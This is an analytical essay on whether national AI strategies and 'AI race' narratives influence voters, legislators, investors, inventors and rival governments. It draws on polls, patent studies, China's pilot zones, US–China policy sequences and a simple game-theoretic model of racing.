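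Voters can want the US to lead in AI without making that their top priority. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if the US might lose its lead to China. Swartz works for Change Research, the polling firm that ran the survey. In the firm's poll a year earlier, most voters had supported keeping the lead and slowing China's progress.

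Some polls with similar results come from organisations that want stricter rules. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll in which three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation.

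Academic research has found similar results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries rated packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. They generally preferred packages that put safety ahead of innovation, and rated even the less popular ones above the middle of the scale.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that answers depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. In 2025, for example, the pollster Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew asked a different question and found far more people concerned about AI than excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a blog post about the two polls, concludes that respondents were not all judging the same thing.

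The question about China has a similar weakness. A choice between stricter rules and the lead assumes that rules might cause the country to lose its lead, but a voter who thinks safer products would sell better can choose the rules without expecting to give anything up. The majority for stricter rules may therefore overstate how much voters would sacrifice for them.

### Emails to state legislators

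Politicians might respond to these stories differently from voters. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a rare experiment on politicians. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to an online seminar on AI. Some emails contained a story, such as one about growing competition with China or one about police arresting an innocent man after a faulty facial recognition match. Others contained expert information, and a control group received only some background on the think tank with the invitation.

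Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to click on a link or sign up. This is a relative increase, for example from 10 offices in every 100 to 13. Expert information worked just as well, and stories about social harm attracted as much interest as those about economics and geopolitics. Competition with China was therefore one of several effective ways to get a legislator's attention.

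A click shows attention rather than belief. It may have come from an aide, because the emails described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* went to legislative offices. State legislators also have no part in writing national strategies.

### Who has to believe a strategy

Bucher and colleagues found that drafters write partly for the public, but a strategy can succeed without persuading the public. Suppose that, in a country of 40 million adults, a strategy convinces 200 people who control large investment funds. A random poll of 2,000 adults would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. The poll would show no change in opinion, even if the 200 were moving billions into AI.

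Survey experiments also miss part of how a strategy might influence investors. In the earlier AI cluster example, the strategy worked only because investors knew the others had read it too. A survey respondent reads a text alone, with no reason to think it has changed anyone else's plans. Null results from such surveys therefore count against simple persuasion much more than against coordination. A better test would have volunteers play the investment game for real money. The experimenter would announce a forecast to the whole group in some sessions and give it to each player privately in others.

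Officials can also act on a narrative they doubt, like the minister who has to meet an adoption target. If the finance ministry favours bids that fit the national strategy, an official who wants money for a new hospital computer system has a reason to call it an AI project.

Some decision-makers seem to accept the race narrative, or at least to use it as a reason. In 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that nothing should get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he issued a version that provides for voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release, instead of 90 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Most voters in the April poll had rejected the same argument about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who recalled that Joe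 Biden's senior officials talked publicly about ethics and jobs, but privately judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from winning.

Politicians do not always give their real reasons, and companies that opposed the testing order had their own reasons to invoke China. Even if both presidents sincerely believed in the race, they may not have got the idea from a strategy. Officials who already saw AI as a contest would have written strategies that described it as one.

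Governments read a rival's strategy for clues about what the rival will do, so they may respond to a declared race even if the rival's voters don't want one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Chinese planners would only need to believe that American officials meant what they wrote.

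Voters still have some influence. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether changes in what the American public said about AI helped to predict what federal policymakers said later. They did for attention to AI in general, but among particular themes they did only for economics, not ethics. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since the same news could reach the public first and policymakers afterwards.

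The public can also obstruct a strategy by refusing to cooperate. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. If enough opponents persuade local authorities to refuse permission, the computing capacity that a strategy promises will arrive late or be built elsewhere.

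## Statistical studies of what happened after AI policies were adopted

A strategy could change what companies and researchers do even if a public survey would detect no change. Statistical studies look for these effects in outcomes, such as patents or investment, after a government adopts an AI policy.

The most relevant study follows AI inventors in 42 countries. After a country's first AI policy, its inventors filed a slightly larger share of unusual patents, but their total output grew more slowly than that of inventors elsewhere. The study's own checks make it doubtful that the policies caused the slower growth. The study is also poor evidence on whether the wording of any strategy mattered.

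### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a government names a group of cities as AI zones. Before the policy, these cities produced 100 AI patents a year and a group of other cities produced 80. Afterwards the figures are 160 and 110. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the other cities from the change in the zones:

(160 − 100) − (110 − 80) = 60 − 30 = 30

The other cities gained 30 patents without the policy. Under the method's assumption that the zones would also have gained 30 without it, the policy produced the remaining 30.

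The parallel-trends assumption is that, without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually test it by checking whether the groups moved together in earlier years. This check can miss a problem if officials chose places for their promise. Suppose the zones gained 60 patents, but officials had picked cities where large AI laboratories were about to open. The zones might have gained 50 of those patents without any policy, so the true effect would be 10. The two groups could still have moved together in earlier years because the laboratories had not yet opened.

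The result also depends on whether "the same change" means the same number of patents or the same percentage. Patents in the other cities grew by 37.5%. At that rate, the zones would have reached 137.5 patents, which puts the effect at 22.5 instead of 30.

Relocation can produce an estimated effect even when the policy adds no patents. Suppose that without the policy the zones would have reached 145 patents and the other cities 125, a gain of 45 each. The policy draws inventors from the other cities into the zones, and 15 patents move with them. The figures become 160 and 110, and the estimate is again 30, although the country has as many patents as it would have had without the policy.

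A difference-in-differences estimate of zero is compatible with AI narratives having a large effect worldwide, which also limits what these studies can show about self-fulfilling strategies. If talk of an AI race led investors everywhere to spend more, spending would rise both where a policy was adopted and where it wasn't, and subtracting one increase from the other would remove the effect.

### Inventors in 42 countries

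Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, analysed about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. They trained a program on patents that the US patent office had labelled as AI, then used it to find AI patents filed elsewhere. Because they followed individual inventors, they could compare each one with his or her own earlier record, which removes fixed differences in talent or national culture.

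The policies came from the OECD's database. A language model classified each entry ten times, and only entries it labelled a national AI policy at least seven times were kept. A country counts as treated from the year of its first such policy.

Countries adopted policies in different years, which complicates the comparison. The first American policy in the data dates from 2011 and the first German one from 2015. A simple regression would use American inventors as part of the comparison group for German ones, even though the American policy might still have been changing what Americans did. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a stacked design. They build a separate dataset for each group of adopters, compare those adopters only with countries that had no policy yet or never adopted one, and then analyse the datasets together.

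In this analysis, a patent counts as novel if no other patent filed in the same year has closely similar text. Novel patents were 0.8 percentage points more likely than other AI patents from the same field, country and year to receive no later citations, and 1.2 points more likely to be among the most-cited 10%.

The main estimates are:

| Outcome per inventor | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied change |
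|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patents that are novel | 2.834 | 2.49 | +2.8 percentage points |
| Number of novel patents | 0.034 | 2.07 | +3% |
| Number of AI patents | −0.095 | −2.58 | −9% |
| Patents weighted by citations | −0.471 | −1.93 | −38% |
| Average citations per patent | −0.355 | −1.73 | −30% |

All the coefficients except the first are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.095 means multiplying by e^−0.095, or about 0.91. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it above about 2 or below about −2. The two estimates for citations are large, but their t-statistics don't reach that threshold.

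The falls are relative, because patents per inventor rose in both groups of countries but rose less in those with policies. One of the checks takes the logarithm of the number of patents, which is undefined for zero, so the figures seem to cover only years in which an inventor filed at least one AI patent. If so, an inventor who gave up on AI would drop out of the data instead of lowering the average.

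### Why support for AI might reduce the number of patents

The proposed explanation is that governments paid inventors to take risks. An earlier version of the study, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, sets this out in a model. An inventor can choose a safe project, which yields one patent worth w, or a risky one, which costs c and yields a patent worth V with probability p. The government gives a grant of G to anyone who chooses the risky project. She chooses it if pV − c + G is at least w, so p must be at least (w + c − G)/V.

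If w is 3, c is 1 and V is 10, the threshold for p is 0.4 without a grant. A grant of 1 lowers it to 0.3, so an inventor with a 0.35 chance of success switches to the risky project. Her country loses one certain patent and gains, on average, 0.35 of a more valuable one. If enough inventors do the same, the country gets fewer patents but more breakthroughs.

In this model the money causes the whole effect, but words could have the same effect. If a strategy convinced inventors that a breakthrough would be worth 13.3 instead of 10, the threshold would also fall to 0.3. As with the subsidised investors earlier, someone who had only the patent figures could not tell the two cases apart.

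Some American evidence fits the explanation. US patents have to disclose government funding, and funded AI patents were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than unfunded ones, and less likely to be among the most-cited 1%. But this doesn't establish that grants made inventors more adventurous, because agencies may have chosen projects that were already unusual.

Liu and colleagues report separate estimates for 25 countries. The novel share fell in 14 of them, although most of those falls are too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. The overall average is positive partly because the share rose in the United States and Japan, which supply about 45% of the inventor records.

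### Whether output recovered

Liu and colleagues describe the path of output as a J-curve, in which performance dips while people learn something new and later climbs above its starting point. They report that output began to recover about three years after the first policy. The recovery was strongest for the most-cited 1% of patents, which were significantly above the comparison group by year eight, although the total number of patents was still below that group's.

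The later part of this curve depends on very few countries. The data end in 2019, so only countries that adopted their first policy by 2011 can be observed eight years later. Of the 25 countries with separate estimates, only the United States did so. Only the United States, Japan and Turkey can be observed for at least five years. The breakthroughs in year eight may therefore reflect other developments in American AI in 2019, when companies were investing heavily in deep learning.

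The year-by-year estimates in the earlier version also fit poorly with a general rebound from year three. The number of patents was 3% lower in the year of adoption, 8% lower one year later, 12% lower two years later, and an average of 15% lower from year three onward. A recovery could have started late in that last period, but it was too weak to lift the average.

### Two readings of the same numbers

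The interpretation changed more between the two versions than the results did. The estimate for the number of patents, −0.095, is the same in both. The earlier version's main finding is that scientists became less productive after their governments began supporting AI. It calls this counterintuitive and suggests that governments may have misallocated money because they could not identify the best projects. The later version describes the policies as "effective" and "largely achieving their stated objectives", and presents the fall in output as a trade-off for ambition.

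The earlier version measures novelty by counting how many similar patents had appeared in the previous year, and it suggests that grants may encourage "safer, incremental projects". The later version uses the share of patents with no similar ones in the same year, and it reports that grants raised this share by 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers' second interpretation may be better than their first, but the fall in output can't be evidence for it, because they had already explained the same fall as a failure of government in an earlier draft.

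### Patents outside AI

A placebo test applies the same method to an outcome that the policy should not affect much. Liu and colleagues used patents that have nothing to do with AI:

| Outcome per inventor | AI patents | Other patents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | −0.095 | −0.097 |
| Patents weighted by citations | −0.471 | −0.405 |
| Average citations per patent | −0.355 | −0.453 |

The table's estimates for other patents are about as large as those for AI patents, though they are less precise and none is statistically significant. The table therefore doesn't support the statement by Liu and colleagues that most of the effects outside AI are "much smaller in magnitude". If AI patents fell no more than other patents did, an AI policy explains little or none of the fall.

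They suggest that a slowdown in AI may have spread to other fields. Some spillover is plausible, but one as large as the original effect is hard to believe, especially since AI was a small part of all patenting. More likely, something slowed patenting in general in these countries relative to the others. China's patent boom could explain this, since China was in the comparison group until 2016, but leaving China out only reduces the fall in AI patents from 9% to 7%.

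Other checks gave mixed results. When the researchers assigned adoption years at random, only about 3% of the simulations produced a comparably strong fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the fall in the number of patents disappears under a different method for handling staggered adoption. The researchers also found that countries already losing AI inventors, relative to other countries, were more likely to adopt a policy. This undermines the comparison of national totals as much as choosing places for their promise would.

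The rise in novelty is more robust, although it shrinks to about one percentage point under the alternative method and is then barely distinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues report no placebo test for it, so patents outside AI may also have become more novel.

### China's pilot zones

Comparing cities within one country avoids many of the differences between nations. In 2019, under the 2017 AI plan, China's Ministry of Science and Technology began naming pilot zones for AI, starting with Beijing. By the end of 2021 there were 18, including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Economists have since published many papers comparing the zones with other Chinese cities, and have reported benefits for outcomes as different as productivity, innovation and carbon emissions.

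The selection of the zones is a serious problem for these comparisons, because the ministry wanted cities that already had strong research, an industrial base and good infrastructure. Such cities might well have pulled ahead after 2019 without being designated, as demand grew for what their companies sold. The pandemic also began within a year of the first designations, and it probably affected cities with many technology firms differently from cities that depended on tourism or heavy industry.

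Many cities also had AI policies before the zones existed. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists local AI initiatives from 2017 and 2018 and describes second-tier cities launching new policies to compete for talent. It also counts 17 national innovation demonstration zones, a separate scheme whose members receive favourable policies. An economist who dates the treatment from 2019 may be measuring the delayed effects of these earlier policies. And if cities compete for the same engineers, some of a zone's gain may have come from other cities, as in the relocation example.

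Some of the many reported benefits could be due to chance. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes that the zones did not affect, using the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Journals are also more likely to publish a false positive than a result showing no effect.

Chance would produce harmful effects as often as beneficial ones, so a shared bias better explains why the studies find improvement in nearly everything they measure. If the cities chosen as zones were already on a better path, comparing them with ordinary cities will make the zones appear to improve jobs, patents and air quality, and each new paper will repeat the error instead of providing independent support. The zones may also really have helped in many ways, since AI has many uses. A useful test would compare them with cities that applied and narrowly missed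 selection, because those cities had similar ambitions and probably similar prospects.

Patent counts can also mislead, because officials who reward firms for each patent can get more patents without getting more invention. Liu and colleagues' findings for China are consistent with this worry. After 2016, Chinese inventors filed about 13% more AI patents than expected from the comparison group, but the share that were novel did not clearly change. On average, 18% of a Chinese inventor's AI patents were novel, compared with 34% for an American inventor. Many inventors may file similar patents because they are all working on the same useful problem, so these figures don't prove that firms are padding their counts. Researchers could look at which patents their owners keep paying to renew, because few firms pay for years to keep a worthless one.

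### When private investors follow the government

Chinese governments have also invested directly in AI companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, with private ones. The government funds spread their money over more of the country and backed firms that looked weaker beforehand. Those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose.

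Private funds tended to follow the government's investments. Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that among AI firms with both government and private funding, 71% received the government's money first.

The fact that government funds invested first is only weak evidence that private investors were reacting to the government. Government funds may invest at an earlier stage, in which case they would usually come first even if private investors ignored them. Private funds were also especially likely to follow when a firm's hometown government had backed it even though it looked unpromising on paper, which is stronger evidence. Local officials may know things about a local firm that a distant investor doesn't, so their investment is most informative in such cases.

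This resembles the expectations mechanism, but the signal here is a payment to a particular company, so the government can lose money if it is wrong about that company. A strategy that praises a whole industry costs little and doesn't help investors identify which firms are good. The faster growth may also have causes other than the investment, such as public contracts or cheap premises from the same local government.

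*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that this kind of investment had been growing rapidly since 2014, three years before China's AI plan, and attributes the growth to a reform of the country's Budget Law. The plan may have directed more of the money towards AI, but it cannot be credited with all the government investment after 2017.

### Separating the text from the money

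An AI policy usually combines words, money, land and official favour. A city that becomes a pilot zone may get grants from the ministry. Its mayor may offer cheap sites to AI firms, and state banks may lend to those firms more readily because they know what Beijing wants. Difference-in-differences estimates the combined effect of all of these.

In the 42-country study, the bundle often contains no national strategy. The first policy is a robotics research programme for the United States, a supercomputing project for Japan, the Alan Turing Institute (a research centre) for Britain, and a law on testing self-driving vehicles for Norway. For Canada, the study uses a directive on automated decisions in government rather than the Pan-Canadian strategy.

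They do break the policies down by type, which comes closest to separating text from money. National strategies fall under "governance", along with coordinating bodies, public consultations and the government's own use of AI:

| Type of policy | Change in novel share (percentage points) | Change in number of AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | +0.4 | −2% |
| Financial support | +2.4 | −9% |
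| Infrastructure, skills and other incentives | +3.6 | −14% |
| Guidance and regulation | −2.3 | −8% |

Only the governance estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would be tempting to conclude that money changes what inventors do and strategies don't.

That conclusion would be premature, because governance policies had money too. The earlier version assigns to governance all of China's recorded AI budget of $2.6 billion a year and $5.3 billion of Saudi Arabia's $6 billion. These figures are partly guesswork, since the researchers lacked detailed accounts and divided budgets equally among subcategories. The estimated effect of governance policies on the novel share is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +2.5 percentage points, so the effect could be as large as the one estimated for financial support.

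Liu and colleagues ran separate regressions on whether a country had a policy and on the size of its budget. Including both in one regression would be a better test with the same data, because the coefficient on having a policy would then estimate the effect of a policy with no budget. The budget figures would need checking first, because the data record a budget of zero for the United Arab Emirates, which may only mean that nobody found a number.

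None of these studies isolates the effect of the text, but several designs could. One would track share prices on the day a strategy is published. Suppose AI companies' shares usually move in line with the market, but on publication day they rise by 3% while the market rises by 1%. The extra 2 percentage points measure how the news changed investors' expectations. Those expectations would include any new subsidies, so a researcher should focus on companies that the strategy praises but that cannot receive its money, such as foreign suppliers. The method also works only if the strategy surprises investors. If newspapers had printed a draft a week earlier, prices would have moved then.

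Unfunded strategies, of which Iida and colleagues found many, offer another chance to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the money. A researcher could compare private AI investment after an unfunded strategy with investment in similar countries that published no strategy. But a government that doesn't fund its strategy may be weak or distracted in other ways, and investors may expect the money to come later. The cleanest case would be a strategy whose budget parliament unexpectedly rejected after publication.

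President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order is an example of the reverse case, in which the wording changes without a change in funding. The order changed federal vocabulary on a known date but left existing contracts and grants alone. If a grander name attracts investment by itself, shares in American AI companies should have risen relative to the market when the news broke. A rise would be evidence of this only if no other AI announcement that day could explain it.

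## American and Chinese plans as answers to each other

Share prices on the day a strategy came out can show how investors reacted, but not how a rival government did, because governments take months or years to respond to one another and react to many other things in the meantime.

The United States and China have published AI plans in turn since 2016, and many writers treat each plan as a reply to the one before. If they are right, a strategy can help cause a race between two countries even if it changes nobody's mind at home. American officials clearly reacted to China's 2017 plan, but there is much less evidence that Chinese officials reacted to American texts, as opposed to American technology and export controls.

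### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests a causal claim by checking each link in one historical sequence against documents and timing. For each link, a researcher works out what she would expect to find if the first event led to the second, and if something else did. She then looks for evidence that fits one account better than the other.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several such tests. A claim fails a "hoop test" if something that must be true for the claim to hold is false. For example, the claim that a plan caused a decision fails if officials made the decision before anyone had seen the plan. Passing this test proves little. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as minutes in which ministers order a strategy because a rival has one. Failing to find a smoking gun also proves little if the government keeps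 its minutes secret, as China's does.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the White House's 2016 reports prompted China's plan. If they did, there might be a 90% chance that the texts would look alike. If they didn't, the chance might still be 60%, because both describe the same technology. Finding a resemblance would then raise the probability that the reports prompted the plan from 50% to only 60%. A memo ordering officials to answer the White House might be 20 times as likely to exist if the reports prompted the plan as if they didn't, so finding one would raise the probability from 50% to about 95%.

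The more links a story has, the less likely they are all right. If a story has six links, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 12%.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the replies to it

The evidence is clearer for an earlier technology race that is now over. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo and described its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. A new institute began the work in 1982, and the government spent about ¥54 billion on it over the next decade.

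Other governments soon announced their own programmes. Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million, £200 million of it public money. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, which cost roughly $1 billion over ten years. American computer firms had already formed a research consortium, and Congress relaxed competition law for such ventures in 1984. The European Community's ESPRIT programme also started in 1984, with 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account, half of it from companies.

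The British programme is the easiest to trace to the Tokyo conference. A British delegation attended, the government appointed a committee under the engineer John Alvey a few months later, and the committee recommended the programme. The link is weaker for the European programme, because Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, was already discussing joint research with the largest electronics companies before the conference. In the United States, DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s and President Reagan was raising military spending anyway, so Japan may have been more an argument for Strategic Computing than a cause of it.

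The Japanese announcement therefore helped start a spending contest, but it did not produce the planned computers. The institute built working machines for running logic programs, but ordinary computers became faster and cheaper so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. The ministry gave the software away in 1992. DARPA moved its money from machine intelligence to faster computing in general. Alvey ended after five years without a successor of similar size, although ESPRIT continued until 1998.

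Unlike the earlier technology, AI already sells. But the case shows that governments can be right that they are in a race, because they are all competing, and still be wrong about what it will lead to.

### From the White House reports to China's plan

The usual account of the American and Chinese sequence runs as follows:

| Date | Document or decision | What it supposedly answered |
|---|---|---|
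| October to December 2016 | Three White House reports on AI | |
| July 2017 | China's New Generation AI Development Plan | The White House reports |
| March 2021 | Final report of the US National Security Commission on AI | China's plan |
| October 2022 | US export controls on advanced chips | The commission's warnings |
| From late 2022 | A stronger Chinese push for home-made chips | The export controls |
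| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Chinese progress |
| August 2025 and March 2026 | China's AI+ initiative and 15th Five-Year Plan | The Action Plan |

The claim that American documents prompted China's strategy comes largely from Elsa Kania, an American analyst who helped to translate the Chinese plan. Kania said in Metz (2018), *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, that the documents "were seemingly the impetus" for it. Metz also found the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to the American reports. Foreign Policy's headline *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) has no qualifier like Kania's "seemingly".

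The best evidence for Kania's view is the timing of China's science "megaprojects" for 2030, described in Ding (2018), *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. In March 2016, AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The shock was not enough to get AI onto the list of 15 megaprojects that the Chinese government announced that July. The White House reports then came out, and in February 2017 the government added AI as the sixteenth. This timing suggests that the reports influenced the decision, though officials may simply have needed longer to design an AI project.

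Ding also translates a 2017 book in which researchers from the technology company Tencent and an institute under China's industry ministry survey other countries' strategies. They write that China "followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy". The plan itself, in DigiChina's translation, describes developed countries as "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies". Ding concludes that American strategy was a reference point for China, but warns of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that others interpret events as we would.

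AlphaGo is the main alternative explanation for the Chinese plan. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" rose when the first White House report appeared, but the year's biggest spike followed the AlphaGo match. Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on the match's implications in April 2016. Two professors who advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and, according to Quartz, said that the Go defeats had influenced the plan's ambitions. Although the professors are anonymous, their involvement makes their account better evidence than a resemblance between texts.

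China had also begun planning before the White House did. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, dates from May 2016. In it, Chinese agencies aimed to reach international parity in AI technology by 2018 and to build a market worth around 100 billion yuan. The White House announced its own AI subcommittee only that month. It did not order a research plan until 15 June, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The Chinese plan therefore cannot have been a reply to the American one.

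*How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He 2017) traces Chinese support for AI-related technology to 2006. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues 2017) attributes the 2017 plan to politics inside the Chinese government, where a "waning" science ministry wanted to stay relevant. Ding notes that the plan put this ministry in charge of implementation and did not mention the other agencies that had shared responsibility in 2016. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich 2018) argues that the government was following a surge in private investment that was already well under way.

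The White House reports were also written with China in view, before China's supposed reply to them. The 2016 research plan called for the United States to "remain a world leader in AI" and showed that China was already publishing more papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI (Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research*).

China would probably have published a national AI plan in 2017 or soon afterwards even without the White House reports. The reports may have influenced the plan's form, and perhaps its priority within the government. American influence is easier to see in military policy. Ding reports that after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, the Chinese military revised its modernisation plans to invest more in AI.

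### American alarm

The link from China's plan to American policy has better evidence, because Americans cited the plan when they explained what they were doing. The plan called for China to catch up by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The reaction began at once, with Axios' headline *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017).

Some of the alarm came from people mistaking China's goal for something it had achieved. Triolo and Goodrich complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States. Ding tried to measure the gap with an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, based on chips, data, research and companies. The United States scored 33 and China 17. Ding says the index is crude, but it suggests that China did not yet hold the position its plan described.

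The American government moved more slowly than the press. Six months after the Chinese plan, experts were complaining to Metz that the White House had done little. President Trump launched an American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019, 19 months after the plan (NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019)). Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

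That sentence is direct evidence that the commissioners had Chinese plans in mind, but they also named resources and progress, which would have worried them even without a plan. The rivalry was also older than the plan. Shine's *China eyes AI leadership globally*, a Chinese news report on the plan's release, notes that the United States was already about to increase its scrutiny of foreign investment in AI. A month before the release, a paper by He for an American think tank had called China "a relative latecomer in the global AI race", so the phrase "AI race" was in use before the plan that supposedly inspired it.

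Without China's plan, Washington would still have treated China as a competitor, but perhaps with less attention to AI. The plan supplied a date, 2030, and a stated aim that senators could quote. It thus affected readers its drafters were not mainly addressing. Creemers and colleagues thought the Chinese side was mostly concerned with domestic problems, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

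### Chip controls and Chinese self-reliance

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The commission had recommended controls on such equipment 19 months earlier, and some of the same people worked on both the recommendation and the restrictions. Transformer names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan among those behind the policy. Matheny had also served on the commission and, before that, co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 research plan.

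This overlap makes it harder to attribute the controls to the commission's report. If officials carried their views on China from one job to the next, they might have introduced the same controls without the report. The United States had also been restricting Chinese access to technology for years. It had cut off the telecoms firm Huawei from many American suppliers in 2019 and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chip-making machines.

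The report may still have helped change American aims. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, where it had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He was speaking at a conference held by the organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

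China's policy of self-reliance long predates the controls, although its reaction to them is the most predictable step in the sequence. Ding describes a national semiconductor policy from June 2014 and a state chip fund that had raised more than $20 billion by early 2018. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to make AI chips 20 times better in performance and energy efficiency than one of Nvidia's.

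Before the controls, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to put up with inferior domestic ones. Afterward, they had to smuggle Nvidia's chips, rent computers abroad, make do with weaker chips or help a Chinese supplier improve. The state also increased its support, raising 344 billion yuan in May 2024 for a third round of its chip fund, about as much as in the first two rounds combined.

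Chinese firms would have lost the same chips if American officials had justified the ban on human rights grounds instead of talking about a race. The controls are therefore strong evidence that one government's AI policy can change another's, but weak evidence that the language used to justify a policy can do so.

### The Action Plan and what came after it

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, describes AI in its first line as a race for "global dominance". It compares this race to the space race and recommends removing regulations that might slow American companies down.

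Chinese progress is the obvious explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that President Trump had been "right to rescind" Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety.

The timing does not support Sacks's argument as an account of why the decision was made. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, and the Republican Party had already promised to repeal it in its platform the previous July. R1 therefore did not cause the turn against regulation, though it may have strengthened the language of the Action Plan six months later. R1 was also the work of a private company, which trained it on Nvidia chips, and not an official reply to the chip controls.

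China's AI+ initiative does not look like a reply to the American Action Plan, although the State Council published it only a month later, in August 2025. The Chinese premier had already announced AI+ in March 2024, so the idea cannot have come from the Action Plan. In the initiative, officials set targets for the use of AI, including more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, they promised only to "explore development paths" for AGI.

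The only evidence that the Action Plan's wording had an effect in China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Critics of race language fear this effect, but the evidence is a single secondhand remark about a debate, not a decision.

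### How talk of a race could cause one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the critics' argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it might lead governments and companies to neglect safety and abandon cooperation. They also accepted that the language reflected real changes, including China's new ambitions.

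In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", or self-fulfilling prophecy. They describe a security dilemma, in which one country builds up its strength for protection. Its rival cannot tell whether the aim is protection or attack, so it builds up too. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up spending more while being less safe.

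A small example shows when words could set this off. Two governments each choose whether to race or hold back, and each values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both hold back, which is worth 4 to each, but holding back alone is the worst outcome and is worth 0. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival also races. If a government thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is therefore better as long as p is below one third. At a p of 0.2, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If the rival then publishes a strategy declaring a race and p rises to 0.5, holding back is worth only 2 and racing 2.5. Both governments end up racing and get 2 each instead of 4,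 although neither wanted this.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, then racing is worth 5 − 3p, which is more than the 4 − 4p from holding back for any value of p. Both governments race even if each is certain that the other will hold back, and no change in the wording of their plans can prevent it.

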